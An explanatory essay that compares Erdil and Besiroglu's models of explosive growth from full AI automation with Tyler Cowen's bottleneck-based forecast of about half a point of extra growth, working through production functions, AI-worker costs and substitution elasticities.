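# Erdil and Besiroglu versus Tyler Cowen on explosive growth from full automation

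## What the two sides claim, and the terms they use

Explosive growth is economic growth about ten times as fast as today's. Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether AI could cause it. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who forecast AI progress, argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that AI able to replace human workers across the economy could plausibly raise growth to 30% a year or more. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI will raise annual growth by about half a percentage point. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 30% depends on AI being able to do most or all human work, while Cowen's figure is a guess about the next few decades, however far automation gets.

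### What the growth rates mean

Both claims concern real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the finished goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Gross world product is the total for all countries. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when gross world product in some year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing with the earlier peak excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 60 and it rose to 90 a year later, that 50% growth would not count.

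Growth compounds, so a growth rate is easiest to picture as the time output takes to double. At a yearly growth rate of g, doubling takes ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. A natural baseline is 2%, since growth in North America has seldom strayed far from it, as Cowen (2025) remarks in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*.

| Yearly growth | What the rate stands for | Years for output to double | Output after ten years, starting at 100 |
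|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | The usual North American pace | 35 | 122 |
| 2.5% | The same, with Cowen's half point added | 28 | 128 |
| 10% | China in its fastest decades | 7.3 | 259 |
| 30% | The threshold for explosive growth | 2.6 | 1,379 |
| 100% | A doubling every year | 1 | 102,400 |

Cowen's extra half point of annual growth would make the economy about 5% larger after ten years, and he grants that people would hardly notice it in any given year. He calls the difference over 30 to 40 years "enormous". On a 2% baseline, it would be 16% to 22% more output, or seven to ten extra years of ordinary growth. That is a large gain, but "enormous" seems a strong word for it unless many of the benefits are ones that GDP measures poorly.

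For the other end of the scale, Erdil has suggested China around the 2000s as a guide to intuition, though he noted that China grew more slowly than he and Besiroglu expect of an automated economy. He was speaking in an interview that Patel published as *AGI is still 30 years away* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that matches people across the board). Besiroglu added that most of the gain from the Industrial Revolution came as new products in transport, food and medicine, rather than as more crops and farmhouses. The definition of explosive growth includes new products, since it refers to output as statistical agencies would measure it under good conditions. So 30% growth need not mean 30% more of everything that people buy now.

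The growth rates cited in this debate vary. Patel gave that interview the subtitle "The economy will literally double every year afterwards", which means annual growth of 100%. Even doubling every two years would require 41% a year. In the interview itself, Patel introduces the subject as growth above 30%, and Erdil also uses 30%. Patel asked Cowen about "20% plus", and Cowen dismissed 40% in his reply. It seems best to treat 30% as Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold and the yearly doubling as a headline. Cowen rejects all of these rates, so the choice does not affect his position.

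### Inputs, outputs and what money can buy more of

Economists describe how an economy makes things with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. The usual inputs are labour, meaning the work that people do, and capital, meaning machines, buildings, computers and other manufactured things that help to make more things. A third term, total factor productivity, covers whatever the amounts of labour and capital leave unexplained. Economists usually read it as technology and organisation. In one of the models that Erdil and Besiroglu use, the formula is

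Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where Y is output, L labour, K capital and A total factor productivity.

For example, a bakery that follows this formula might have ten bakers and ten ovens and make 1,000 loaves a day. Doubling only the ovens raises output to about 1,230 loaves, doubling only the bakers raises it to about 1,620, and doubling both raises it to 2,000. If the owner organises the shift better and this raises A by 10%, the same bakers and ovens produce 10% more bread.

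Ovens are an accumulable input, meaning the bakery can sell bread and use the proceeds to buy more of them. A single shop can also hire bakers from the shop next door, but a whole country cannot turn its savings into workers, because their number depends on births and migration. An economy that keeps investing therefore adds ovens to a roughly fixed number of bakers, and each new oven adds less output than the one before. Now suppose someone sells a machine that does everything a baker does. The bakery can then buy both inputs with its bread money and keep doubling without running short of workers. If some of the money also goes into research that raises A, doubling all the inputs can more than double the output, which economists call increasing returns to scale. The growth models behind the 30% figure start from the assumption that machines can replace workers in this way.

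Erdil drew the same distinction when Patel asked whether China's boom was already an example of what AI would do. He answered that China had accumulated a huge amount of capital and adopted a lot of technology, but its labour force had not grown nearly as much. He said that with AI, labour and capital would grow together.

A bottleneck is an input or task that does not grow with the others and so limits total output. Cowen's objections rely heavily on bottlenecks, and so does the case for explosive growth. Erdil told Patel that growth is as slow as it is today because humans are the bottleneck, both as workers and as discoverers. The two sides disagree about how many scarce inputs would remain once human labour was no longer one of them, and how much those inputs would limit growth.

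### How the exchange ran, and who took part

Erdil and Besiroglu never debated Cowen face to face. Their 2023 paper, as revised in July 2024, already contained replies to nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks. Patel interviewed Cowen on stage at the Progress Conference in 2024 and released the recording on 9 January 2025. On 3 February, Cowen published his reasons in nine numbered points. Patel's interview with Erdil and Besiroglu followed on 17 April 2025. In a late chapter on reasons not to expect explosive growth, he raised objections similar to Cowen's. Patel therefore argued against both sides in turn, but neither could ask the other a follow-up question, so some of their arguments do not address each other.

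When they wrote the paper, both men worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI and that Besiroglu co-founded. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, supported the project. In April 2025, the month of their interview, they left to start their own company. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, three former Epoch researchers launched Mechanize, a San Francisco firm that trains AI agents to write software. The firm's website gives its long-term goal as "the full automation of valuable work across the economy", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Patel is an investor in Mechanize and disclosed this when he published the interview.

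Both men have since moved to Google. In August 2026 SiliconANGLE relayed a Business Insider report that Google was discussing paying about $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. The deal went through, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese summary of a later Business Insider report. It says that Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in August, that more than ten Mechanize engineers also moved, and that Mechanize continues under a new chief executive, Guive Assadi. The evidence for Erdil's move is better, since Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces him as a researcher at Google DeepMind.

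These interests deserve some weight, but more for some claims than for others. The growth argument is older than Mechanize, and anyone can check its algebra. The founder of an automation company has a reason to emphasize how much automation would be worth and to promise it soon, but Erdil and Besiroglu expect it later than most people in their industry do. Cowen has no comparable company, but as a well-known economist he has his public half-point prediction to defend.

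### A conditional claim and a forecast

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that if AI can broadly replace human labour, explosive growth plausibly follows. The purest case is full automation, in which AI and robots can do every task that people now do for pay. The claim doesn't include a date for this, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still expect ordinary growth for the rest of the century if they think robots will remain clumsy or governments will forbid their use.

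Cowen's half point is a different sort of claim, because it combines how capable AI will become, how fast organisations will adopt it, and how much the public will tolerate. People still work in the world he describes. They sit on committees, run drug trials, and are the weak members of teams that include AI. That world does not meet Erdil and Besiroglu's condition of full automation, so slow growth there would not count against their claim. They may not disagree with him much about such a world. Erdil told Patel that an AI able to book flights would have little effect on the economy, because even a travel agent spends most of the day on other things. Cowen expects the period before full automation to be long, mainly because he thinks diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, households and public bodies after its invention, will be slow.

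But the dispute is about more than timing. Patel asked Cowen to forget about AI and suppose that the world's labour force doubled tomorrow. Cowen expected energy use to double eventually but was unsure what would happen to growth. He said he did not find the standard models, in which more people means more ideas, very predictive. In his written list, Cowen adds that AI is not well described as extra labour, extra capital or extra productivity, though it is partly each. This objection is to the conditional claim itself, so it would apply even if full automation came next year.

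### How sure they are, and how soon they expect it

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at "about even" that widespread automation will occur and lead to explosive growth by the end of this century. Each of these two steps must be at least as likely as both together. If they thought automation was 80% likely by 2100, even odds overall would imply about a 63% chance that explosive growth follows from it. They warn against high confidence in the estimate because some counterarguments are credible and the estimate relies on applying economic models well beyond the conditions in which they have been tested.

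The podcast sounds more certain. Patel introduces the pair as "convinced we'll see explosive economic growth", and the subtitle states no condition. Some of this certainty comes from how the episode is presented. Erdil's words are often milder, for example when he says there is no fundamental reason why growth could not be much faster than it is. Much of the interview is also about what would happen after automation, which leaves out one of the two uncertain steps, reaching automation in the first place. Cowen calls the half point "very much a guess", but he is far less tentative about the direction, and he repeatedly promised Patel that it was all going to take a while.

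In April 2025, Patel asked when to expect a drop-in remote worker, an AI that could take over a computer-based job without the employer reorganising the work around it. Erdil said around 2045 for an AI that could do literally everything people can do remotely. Besiroglu's estimate was about five years earlier. They reasoned from the previous decade, in which AI had gained one major ability roughly every three years: games first, then language, then reasoning and coding. Over the same period, the computing power behind the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude. Besiroglu thought perhaps three or four more were possible before AI took up a sizeable share of world output, and AI still lacked several abilities, such as staying coherent over long projects. Patel objected that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, a trend that would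 reach tasks of a month or even a year by 2030.

Erdil has since moved some way towards that view. In November 2026 Patel gave Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040, meaning that Erdil thinks it is equally likely to come before or after then. His earlier date of 2045 covered only remote work, so if "full automation" includes physical work, his view has shifted by more than those five years. Erdil also gave a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. In 2025 Besiroglu had said that an AI finishing an unfamiliar, newly released video game would change his mind substantially. Erdil now expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the online games shop, during 2027.

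Both of Erdil's dates, 2045 and 2040, fall within the 30 to 40 years over which Cowen expects his extra half point of annual growth to compound. If Erdil is right about the date and the conditional claim is also true, Cowen's forecast will prove wrong well before that period ends.

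## The case for 30% growth from full automation

Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments for explosive growth: increasing returns to scale, the speed at which an AI workforce could expand, and a one-off jump in output as AI takes over existing work. All three treat AI as a substitute for human labour that can be accumulated. The increasing-returns argument also depends on research continuing to raise productivity. The workforce argument holds even if technology does not improve, and the one-off jump can happen even if people still do some of the work.

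### Increasing returns to scale

The model has two equations. Output is

Y = A × K^β

where A is total factor productivity and K is the stock of everything that investment can enlarge. After full automation, K includes AI workers as well as machines. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to K, so that with β at 1, doubling K doubles output. The other equation describes how research raises productivity:

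(1/A) × dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of productivity, I is spending on research, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A higher λ means extra research money buys more progress. A higher φ means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as technology advances.

Suppose output rises by 10% and investment rises with it. K eventually rises by 10% too, which adds about β × 10% to output. Productivity also rises, by about λ/φ × 10%, before the growing difficulty of finding ideas absorbs the extra research money. If these two gains together exceed the original 10%, each round of growth pays for a bigger one. Growth therefore accelerates when

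λ/φ + β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ ≈ 0.32 for the US economy from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so growth accelerates if β is above 0.68. With a fixed human workforce, K covers only capital and β is about 0.3. A 10% rise in output then leads to a further rise of only about 6%, and the process fades unless the population grows. With AI workers and β at 1, the further rise is about 13%. One reason to expect a β near 1 is that an exact copy of every factory and its workers should produce as much as the original. Inputs that nobody can copy, such as land, would lower β, but growth would still accelerate if they made up less than about a third of the weight in production.

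Erdil and Besiroglu give weight to this model partly because it fits past growth. Growth sped up over the centuries when better technology supported a larger population, and it stopped speeding up in the twentieth century as population growth slowed. They grant that historians and economists who see institutions as the deeper cause of growth would have less reason to expect a larger workforce to speed it up again.

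However, meeting this condition means only that growth accelerates, and it could still take a long time to reach 30%. If β and λ are both 1, the paper's formulas imply that the growth rate rises with roughly the fourth root of output. An automated economy that started at 3% a year would then take more than a century to reach 30%, and its output would have grown over 10,000-fold by then. So for growth to reach 30% soon, it must already be fast when the acceleration begins, which increasing returns do not ensure.

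### A workforce that grows through investment

The workforce argument is about that starting speed. It uses the formula from the bakery example, Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, but L now counts AI workers alongside human ones and K means ordinary capital. A stays constant. The two stocks change as follows:

dL/dt = s × f × Y / c − δ_L × L

dK/dt = s × (1 − f) × Y − δ_K × K

Here s is the share of output that the economy saves, f is the part of those savings that goes into AI workers, and c is the dollar cost of adding an AI that does one person's work. The δ terms are depreciation, the share of each stock that wears out in a year. In the long run, growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes into AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu set A from US figures for 2019 (about $20 trillion of output, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital) and find a long-run growth rate of

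g ≈ 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7)

before depreciation. For g to reach 30%, the cost must satisfy

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000 per AI worker

To estimate c, they assume that AI software could match the efficiency of the human brain. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a best guess that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a dollar of computer hardware performs 2 × 10^18 operations a year, so the hardware for one AI worker costs about $15,000. At that cost, the economy has to save about 20% of its output. Western countries have saved that much in the past, and several East Asian countries have saved far more.

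The hardware figure seems to be a mistake. The paper derives it from Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, using a price of $30,000, an energy bill of $30,000 over three years, and 40% use of a top speed of 4 × 10^15 operations a second. Those inputs give about 8 × 10^17 operations per dollar-year. The published figure is close to what a dollar buys over all three years. With the correction, an AI worker costs about $36,000. Besiroglu still used $30,000 as the price of an H100 in the April 2025 interview, so using the later price doesn't change the estimate.

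The table applies the paper's growth formula to several costs.

| Cost of an AI worker | What the cost assumes | Growth at 20% saving, before depreciation | Saving needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | A tenth of the paper's figure | 150% | 4% |
| $15,000 | The paper's figure | 30% | 20% |
| $36,000 | The paper's chip inputs, recalculated | 16% | 37% |
| $86,000 | The same, with a $100,000 robot for every second AI worker | 9% | 68% |
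| $150,000 | Ten times the paper's figure | 6% | 100% |

The last row describes a real possibility. Carlsmith's higher estimate of the brain's computation is 10^16 operations a second, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at current prices if that estimate is right.

Depreciation would lower growth further. Erdil and Besiroglu treat it as negligible, yet they assume a chip that lasts three years, so about a third of the AI workforce would need replacing annually. That alone would take about 23 percentage points off the growth rate. They acknowledge in a footnote that if both stocks wear out at 30% a year, saving has to double to 40% to keep growth at 30%. At 20% saving, growth would be zero. Slow construction would also reduce growth. In an appendix, they find that a plausible lag in the response of investment cuts growth to about 62% of its original value.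 They regard this as small compared with their other uncertainties, but it would reduce 30% growth to less than 19%.

At 2023 prices, adding AI workers would not produce explosive growth with ordinary saving. The workforce argument therefore relies on computing becoming much cheaper by the time AI can do all human work. The paper cites a trend of hardware prices halving about every two and a half years, which would make computing 16 times cheaper in a decade. The $36,000 AI worker would then cost about $2,250, and the formula would give growth above 100% a year, more than enough to allow for depreciation and delay. AI workers might also be better value than people with the same computing power, because a developer can train a system once and run any number of copies of the best version.

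Robots may not become cheap at the same pace. Erdil and Besiroglu leave them out of c, but note that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000. If half of AI workers needed one at that price, growth at a 20% saving rate would be about 13% before depreciation, even if the chips cost almost nothing. They expect robot prices to fall as factories make more robots. Growth depends heavily on the cost of robots, which they list among their open questions.

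### What a chip could earn, and why China is a poor guide

In the Patel interview, Besiroglu gave a shorter version of the calculation. An H100 performs roughly as many operations as a brain. If it ran software as good as the brain's, it could do work that American employers pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year for. At a price of $30,000, it would pay for itself in four to seven months. Besiroglu concluded that the economy might double in about a year.

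This leaves out buildings, robot bodies, and electricity, which on the paper's figures costs as much over three years as the chip. It also assumes that the owners spend all the earnings on more chips. If they reinvested a fifth, buying a second chip would take one and a half to three years.

Wages would also fall, because each additional AI worker competes with the others for the same machines and buildings, which makes its work less valuable. The paper's model includes this effect. With AI workers at $36,000 each, the ordinary capital per worker would fall in the long run from about $390,000 to $15,000, and what an extra worker adds to output would fall from about $78,000 a year to $30,000. Payback would then take about 15 months, which is still quick but much slower than a calculation at today's wages suggests.

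Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive. They still think most people would become much better off, because people also receive income from investments. The predicted fall in wages is hard to reconcile with how their company, Mechanize, presented its market at its launch in April 2025. Fortune reported that the company's website called the potential "absurdly large" and cited the roughly $18 trillion a year that American workers earn. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for 'Automation of All Work'* gives the worldwide figure as about $60 trillion. Those sums are what labour costs while it is scarce. If AI made labour abundant, nobody could collect $60 trillion a year for supplying the same amount.

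The exponents in the production function can also be used to quantify Erdil's point that China's boom scaled up capital but not labour. With labour fixed, a 15% rise in capital adds only about 4% to output, whereas a 15% rise in both adds the full 15%. To get 30% growth from capital alone, a country would have to more than double its capital stock every year. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's output grew by about 15% in its best years, which does support their case on a narrower point, that a large economy can build quickly. To grow by 30%, an automated economy would need to expand its capital at twice that rate, though AI would help do the building.

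Patel also asked who would consume all the extra output. Besiroglu answered that average income worldwide is about $10,000 a year, while some people make millions and still find uses for more. Erdil conceded that making a hundred times more of today's products might run into diminishing returns, but said that new kinds of products would help avoid this.

### A one-off jump from rapid automation

Suppose that AI never raises the long-run growth rate. Output could still jump to a higher level as AI takes over existing tasks, and if the jump happened quickly enough, growth would be explosive while it lasted. Erdil and Besiroglu model output as a combination of many tasks:

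Y = A × (∫ I_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

I_i is the amount of input to task i, and the integral adds up all the tasks. ρ is negative, which makes the tasks complements, so a shortage in one limits how much the others can add to output. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1 − ρ).

Let f be the fraction of tasks that AI cannot do cheaply, and suppose that AI supplies unlimited input to all the others. Output then rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), which is 100 when f is 10% and ρ is −1. A factor of ten comes from the abundance of input in the automated tasks. The other factor of ten comes from people moving out of those tasks, which puts ten times as many workers on each remaining task.

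| Tasks left to people | Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output | Longest period that gives 30% average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 100-fold | 18 years |
| 10% | 0.33 | 32-fold | 13 years |
| 25% | 0.5 | 16-fold | 11 years |
| 25% | 0.33 | 8-fold | 8 years |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider an elasticity of 0.33 pessimistic because a review of US studies found values from 0.45 to 0.87. But those studies concern substitution between labour and capital, and tasks might substitute for one another more or less easily than labour and capital do.

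The assumption of unlimited AI input is a bigger problem. If AI supplied only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold even under full automation. By the paper's estimate, all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most 100 million brain-equivalents, fewer than the number of people working in the United States. A sudden jump would therefore require an enormous stock of chips before automation or a very fast build-up afterwards, which raises the questions of cost and delay again. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument less robust than the other two.

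### A larger model with gradual automation

In March 2025, shortly before Erdil and Besiroglu left Epoch AI, the institute released a model that combines a growing AI workforce with task-by-task automation. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), gives output as

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

K is capital other than computers, F is an input in fixed supply, such as land, and T combines all the tasks that workers perform. People can do every task, and AI "digital workers" can do a share that grows with the computing power available to train and run AI. An imaginary planner divides output among consumption, chips, research into better chips and software, and ordinary capital to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The model also includes a cost that grows with the square of investment, which makes rapid expansion more expensive.

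GATE also holds A constant, so AI raises output only by adding labour. The model therefore does not test the increasing-returns argument. Epoch's researchers left out productivity growth partly because it often produces growth without limit, which their method cannot handle.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the model's announcement, gives growth during automation as 2 to 20 times the usual 3%, or roughly 6% to 60% a year. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth could pass 20% when AI had automated only 30% of tasks, and could pass 30% when it had automated 50% to 70%. This surprised them, but the one-off jump would produce roughly the same growth. With their default elasticity of about 0.6, unlimited AI input in 30% of tasks would multiply the labour input by about 2.5. If that increase took five years and capital kept pace, output would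 grow about 20% a year.

Potlogea and Ho then made the model less favourable to growth by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors doubt whether full automation is possible, and that workers cannot move to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. Growth was still 12% with 40% of tasks automated, and it still became explosive around full automation.

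GATE's other predictions are harder to believe. Its default version has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The optimal investment in AI for 2025 in the model is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Accounting for investors' doubts and unrewarded research lowers the initial figure only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho suggest several possible reasons why actual investment is so much lower, including regulation and the cost of robots, but could not identify the main one. They think the gap is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it is also evidence against the model, since its fast growth depends on that investment. GATE also assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, so it has the same weakness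 on robots as the workforce argument.

### Ordinary work matters more than research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Matthew Barnett, the third founder of Mechanize, argued that AI scientists will not be the main source of explosive growth, though the increasing-returns argument might suggest they will be. They estimated that private and public research together raised US productivity by about 0.4% a year between 1988 and 2022. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year, so research accounts for only a fifth of the growth. About half came from workers having more capital.

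They also estimate that a given percentage increase in labour raises output about five times as much as the same increase in research, and that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research staff. They think automating research alone would still add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But automating ordinary work would create a far larger economy, in which technology could then improve through practice and better management as well as formal research.

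This weakens the 2023 paper's estimate that λ/φ ≈ 0.32. The estimate comes from Bloom and colleagues, who attribute all productivity growth to research, an assumption Erdil and Barnett now call unsupported. If research explains only half of productivity growth, halving 0.32 to match means that β must exceed 0.84 for growth to accelerate, which leaves about half as much room for inputs that investment cannot increase. Learning through practice would make up some of the difference, because a larger economy provides more practice, but the essay doesn't estimate how much.

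This case depends on someone building AI that replaces workers outright. In another Mechanize essay, *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that companies will inevitably do so, because a system that does a whole job is far more useful than a tool that helps a person do it. That usefulness is a good reason to expect companies to try, but it does not show that they will succeed with physical work, or at what price, and the growth rate is highly sensitive to both.

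## Cowen's bottleneck objection and the replies

Cowen doubts these growth models because he thinks shortages of things AI does not supply will limit what extra AI labour can produce. He says he is as optimistic about AI models as the weighted average of what he hears from people in the field, but he expects humans to be the bottleneck.

### Cowen's argument

Cowen begins with cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take a rising share of spending. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. But the players' pay has to keep up with wages in industries where output per worker has soared, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. As products from the fast-improving industries get cheaper, they make up a smaller share of total spending, and the growth of the whole economy slows towards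 that of its slow sectors.

In the stage interview with Patel, Cowen listed the parts of the US economy that he expects to use AI poorly. He guessed that government consumption is 18% of the economy, health care almost 20% and education 6% or 7%. He added non-profits, whose size he did not know, and put the total at half. This total is probably too high because the categories overlap. Government consumption includes public schools, and many hospitals are non-profits.

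Patel objected that cost disease comes from a shortage of workers, and AI could give every barbershop 1,000 times as many. Cowen answered that the problem is more general. If production needs five inputs and one of them, intelligence, becomes abundant, the other four limit output more tightly and additional intelligence is worth less. He said that most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, though the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce. He also cited energy as a limit, since new nuclear plants could take ten years or more. Even if AI produced ten times as many good drug ideas, the number of new medicines would still depend on how fast the US Food and Drug Administration approves them.

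Cowen worries most about the human input. He argues that in some settings the worst performer limits the whole team, as when a basketball team keeps giving up points because of its weakest defender. Where AI does well, the worst performer will soon be the human, so a smarter model will add little. He adds that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests that more intelligence does not raise productivity dramatically.

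The wage evidence seems weak against Erdil and Besiroglu because it concerns making workers smarter, whereas their models mostly add workers. A hospital with twice as many doctors can treat more patients even if the doctors are no smarter than before.

Cowen doubts that standard growth models fit AI. He explains why by comparing AI to Star Trek technology landing in the backyard, which people must then work out how to combine with everything else they do. The comparison describes today's AI well but is less convincing for full automation, when AI workers could simply take over existing jobs.

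### What happens if half the economy lags

Erdil and Besiroglu accept cost disease. In their own interview with Patel, they complain that the objection comes without numbers, so nobody can tell whether it implies an economy that doubles every two years or every five. They want critics to name the lagging task, give its share of output and estimate how badly a shortage of it would limit everything else. They also want critics to count the workers who would move into that task once AI had taken their old jobs.

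The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative price of an input raises its relative use by only about 5%. Buyers therefore spend a smaller share of their money on the input that became cheaper, as in cost disease.

Suppose that half of output comes from tasks that AI can do without limit, and that people still do the rest. Writing σ for the elasticity, total output rises by a factor of

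2^(σ/(1−σ)) if people stay in their old sectors, and

2^(1/(1−σ)) if the workers whom AI replaces double the output of the other half.

At an elasticity of 0.5, output doubles in the first case and quadruples in the second. Drug development shows why. If a medicine takes ten years to discover and ten to test, instant discovery would cut the total from 20 years to ten. Doubling the speed of testing as well would cut it to five.

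| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output if people stay | Years of 30% growth | Rise in output if people move | Years of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 1.1 | 2.7-fold | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2.6 | 4-fold | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 5-fold | 6.2 | 10-fold | 8.8 |

The boom eventually ends, which supports Cowen's objection. Once the automated half stops limiting output, growth falls back to the pace of the human half. Most of the gain also comes early. At an elasticity of 0.5, if no workers move between the halves, ten times as much output from the automated half raises total output by 82% and reduces that half's share of spending from 50% to 9%. A hundred times as much raises total output by only 98%.

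Erdil and Besiroglu's case also has some support, because growth could briefly be explosive even if half the economy never used AI, as long as the other half changed within a few years. If the change took 30 years, doubling output would add only about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, and quadrupling it would add about 4.7.

Both of those figures are well above Cowen's half point, so bottlenecks alone do not explain his forecast. Half a point a year adds up to 16% over 30 years. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the economy would gain that much if the half that uses AI well produced about 38% more than it otherwise would have. An AI that could do all the work in that half should raise its output by more than this, so Cowen's number depends mainly on slow adoption.

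Full automation changes the result because the ceiling on output exists only while people still do some of the work. If people still produced 1% of output, the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 and no workers moved into the remaining human tasks, total output could still rise a hundredfold. Once people do none of the work, the formula has no ceiling, and output can grow as fast as investment adds machines and AI workers, unless something other than labour limits it.

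### Land, energy and goods that people want from people

Erdil and Besiroglu consider land, energy and the speed at which an economy can build capital the most plausible such limits. By their figures, the Earth receives about 1,000 times as much solar energy as people use, and people have built on only about one sixty-seventh of the habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold with no gain in efficiency, which would permit explosive growth if the transition took 20 years or less. The 20-year figure is slightly too generous, since a hundredfold rise over 20 years is 26% a year, below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. At 30%, output would grow a hundredfold in under 18 years, and the economy would run out of habitable land to build on in 16.

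A bigger weakness is that the distance to a ceiling does not show how fast anyone can approach it. Habitable land includes farms and forests that people would want to keep. Sunlight is plentiful, but collecting it takes panels, cables and permits. Energy supply can be built up through investment, so Cowen's point about power plants is best read as a claim about how long they take to build.

Erdil and Besiroglu also try to estimate the risk of a bottleneck that nobody has thought of. Growth sped up roughly thirtyfold from the farming era before population growth began to limit it. Treating that as one bottleneck per thirtyfold acceleration, they get a 40% chance that another appears before growth speeds up a further tenfold. They put the chance that such a bottleneck would prevent explosive growth substantially lower, partly because a rapidly expanding AI workforce could still produce such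 growth for a while. A single historical case is weak evidence for either estimate.

Some work may stay human because customers prefer it. Computers play better chess than any person, yet top players still earn money from tournaments, and many people may want a human therapist or teacher. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that 5% to 10% of today's tasks are of this kind, and that the elasticity of substitution between these and other goods is about 0.7. Output could then rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 before the preference for human work stopped it. Their calculation assumes that everyone moves into the remaining human jobs. If no one moved, the same formula would still give a rise by a factor of roughly 200 to 1,100.

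Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think this preference for human workers is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and on their assumptions they are right. Their least favourable case leaves 25% of tasks to people. That is well below Cowen's half, but his figure counts whole sectors, which include a lot of work, such as hospital billing, that few customers care to have a person do. They also point out that chip production, energy use and military strength could grow explosively even if GDP did not. That would matter for the world's future, but it does not answer Cowen, whose forecast is about GDP.

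### When the worst performer sets the pace

Cowen calls his point about weak team members the O-ring model. The economist Michael Kremer developed the model in 1993 and named it after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's version, output is the product of how well each task is done, so failure at one task can ruin the entire output. When Patel raised the model, Besiroglu replied that a product of terms is "pretty optimistic" about bottlenecks, because it can grow without limit even if one term stays fixed.

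Whether Besiroglu is right depends on how the tasks combine. Suppose two tasks matter equally, and AI does one 100 times better while a person does the other as well as before. If output is the product of the two, scaled so that doubling both doubles the total, it rises tenfold and can keep rising as the AI improves. If the elasticity of substitution between the tasks is 0.5, output roughly doubles. If output equals the worse of the two, it does not rise, however good the AI becomes. Cowen describes this last case, in which the elasticity is zero, so Besiroglu answered a model with a weaker bottleneck than the one Cowen had in mind.

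The reply faces a problem even in Kremer's version, where each task's quality is a fraction of perfect performance. Ten tasks each done at 90% quality yield about 35% of the full value. If AI does nine of them perfectly, the yield rises to 90%, and improving the AI further adds nothing. Unlimited growth requires tasks in which AI can keep increasing output as well as reducing mistakes.

Erdil made a stronger reply, which works even if the worst task limits total output. When AI takes over half the tasks, the people who used to do them can move to the other half, where twice as many workers can produce twice as much. This helps wherever adding workers increases output. It doesn't help in Cowen's basketball example, because a team cannot put a sixth defender on the court. Adding members also rarely speeds up a slow committee.

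Patel then suggested that many humans in an AI-run firm might contribute nothing or do harm, which would lower the whole product. Besiroglu asked why anyone would keep them involved. That is a good answer under full automation, since the firm can leave them out. But Cowen expects laws and habits to keep people in the firm, where they would continue to limit what it can do.

### Weak links and the record of past automation

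*Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford, gives the most careful economic version of the bottleneck argument. They treat every task as a weak link, meaning that production needs all of them and unlimited output of some cannot make up for a shortage of others. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, below the 0.33 that Erdil and Besiroglu call pessimistic. Studies usually measure substitution between capital and labour instead. Jones and Tonetti argue that this overstates substitution between tasks, because it can also include firms shifting tasks from workers to machines.

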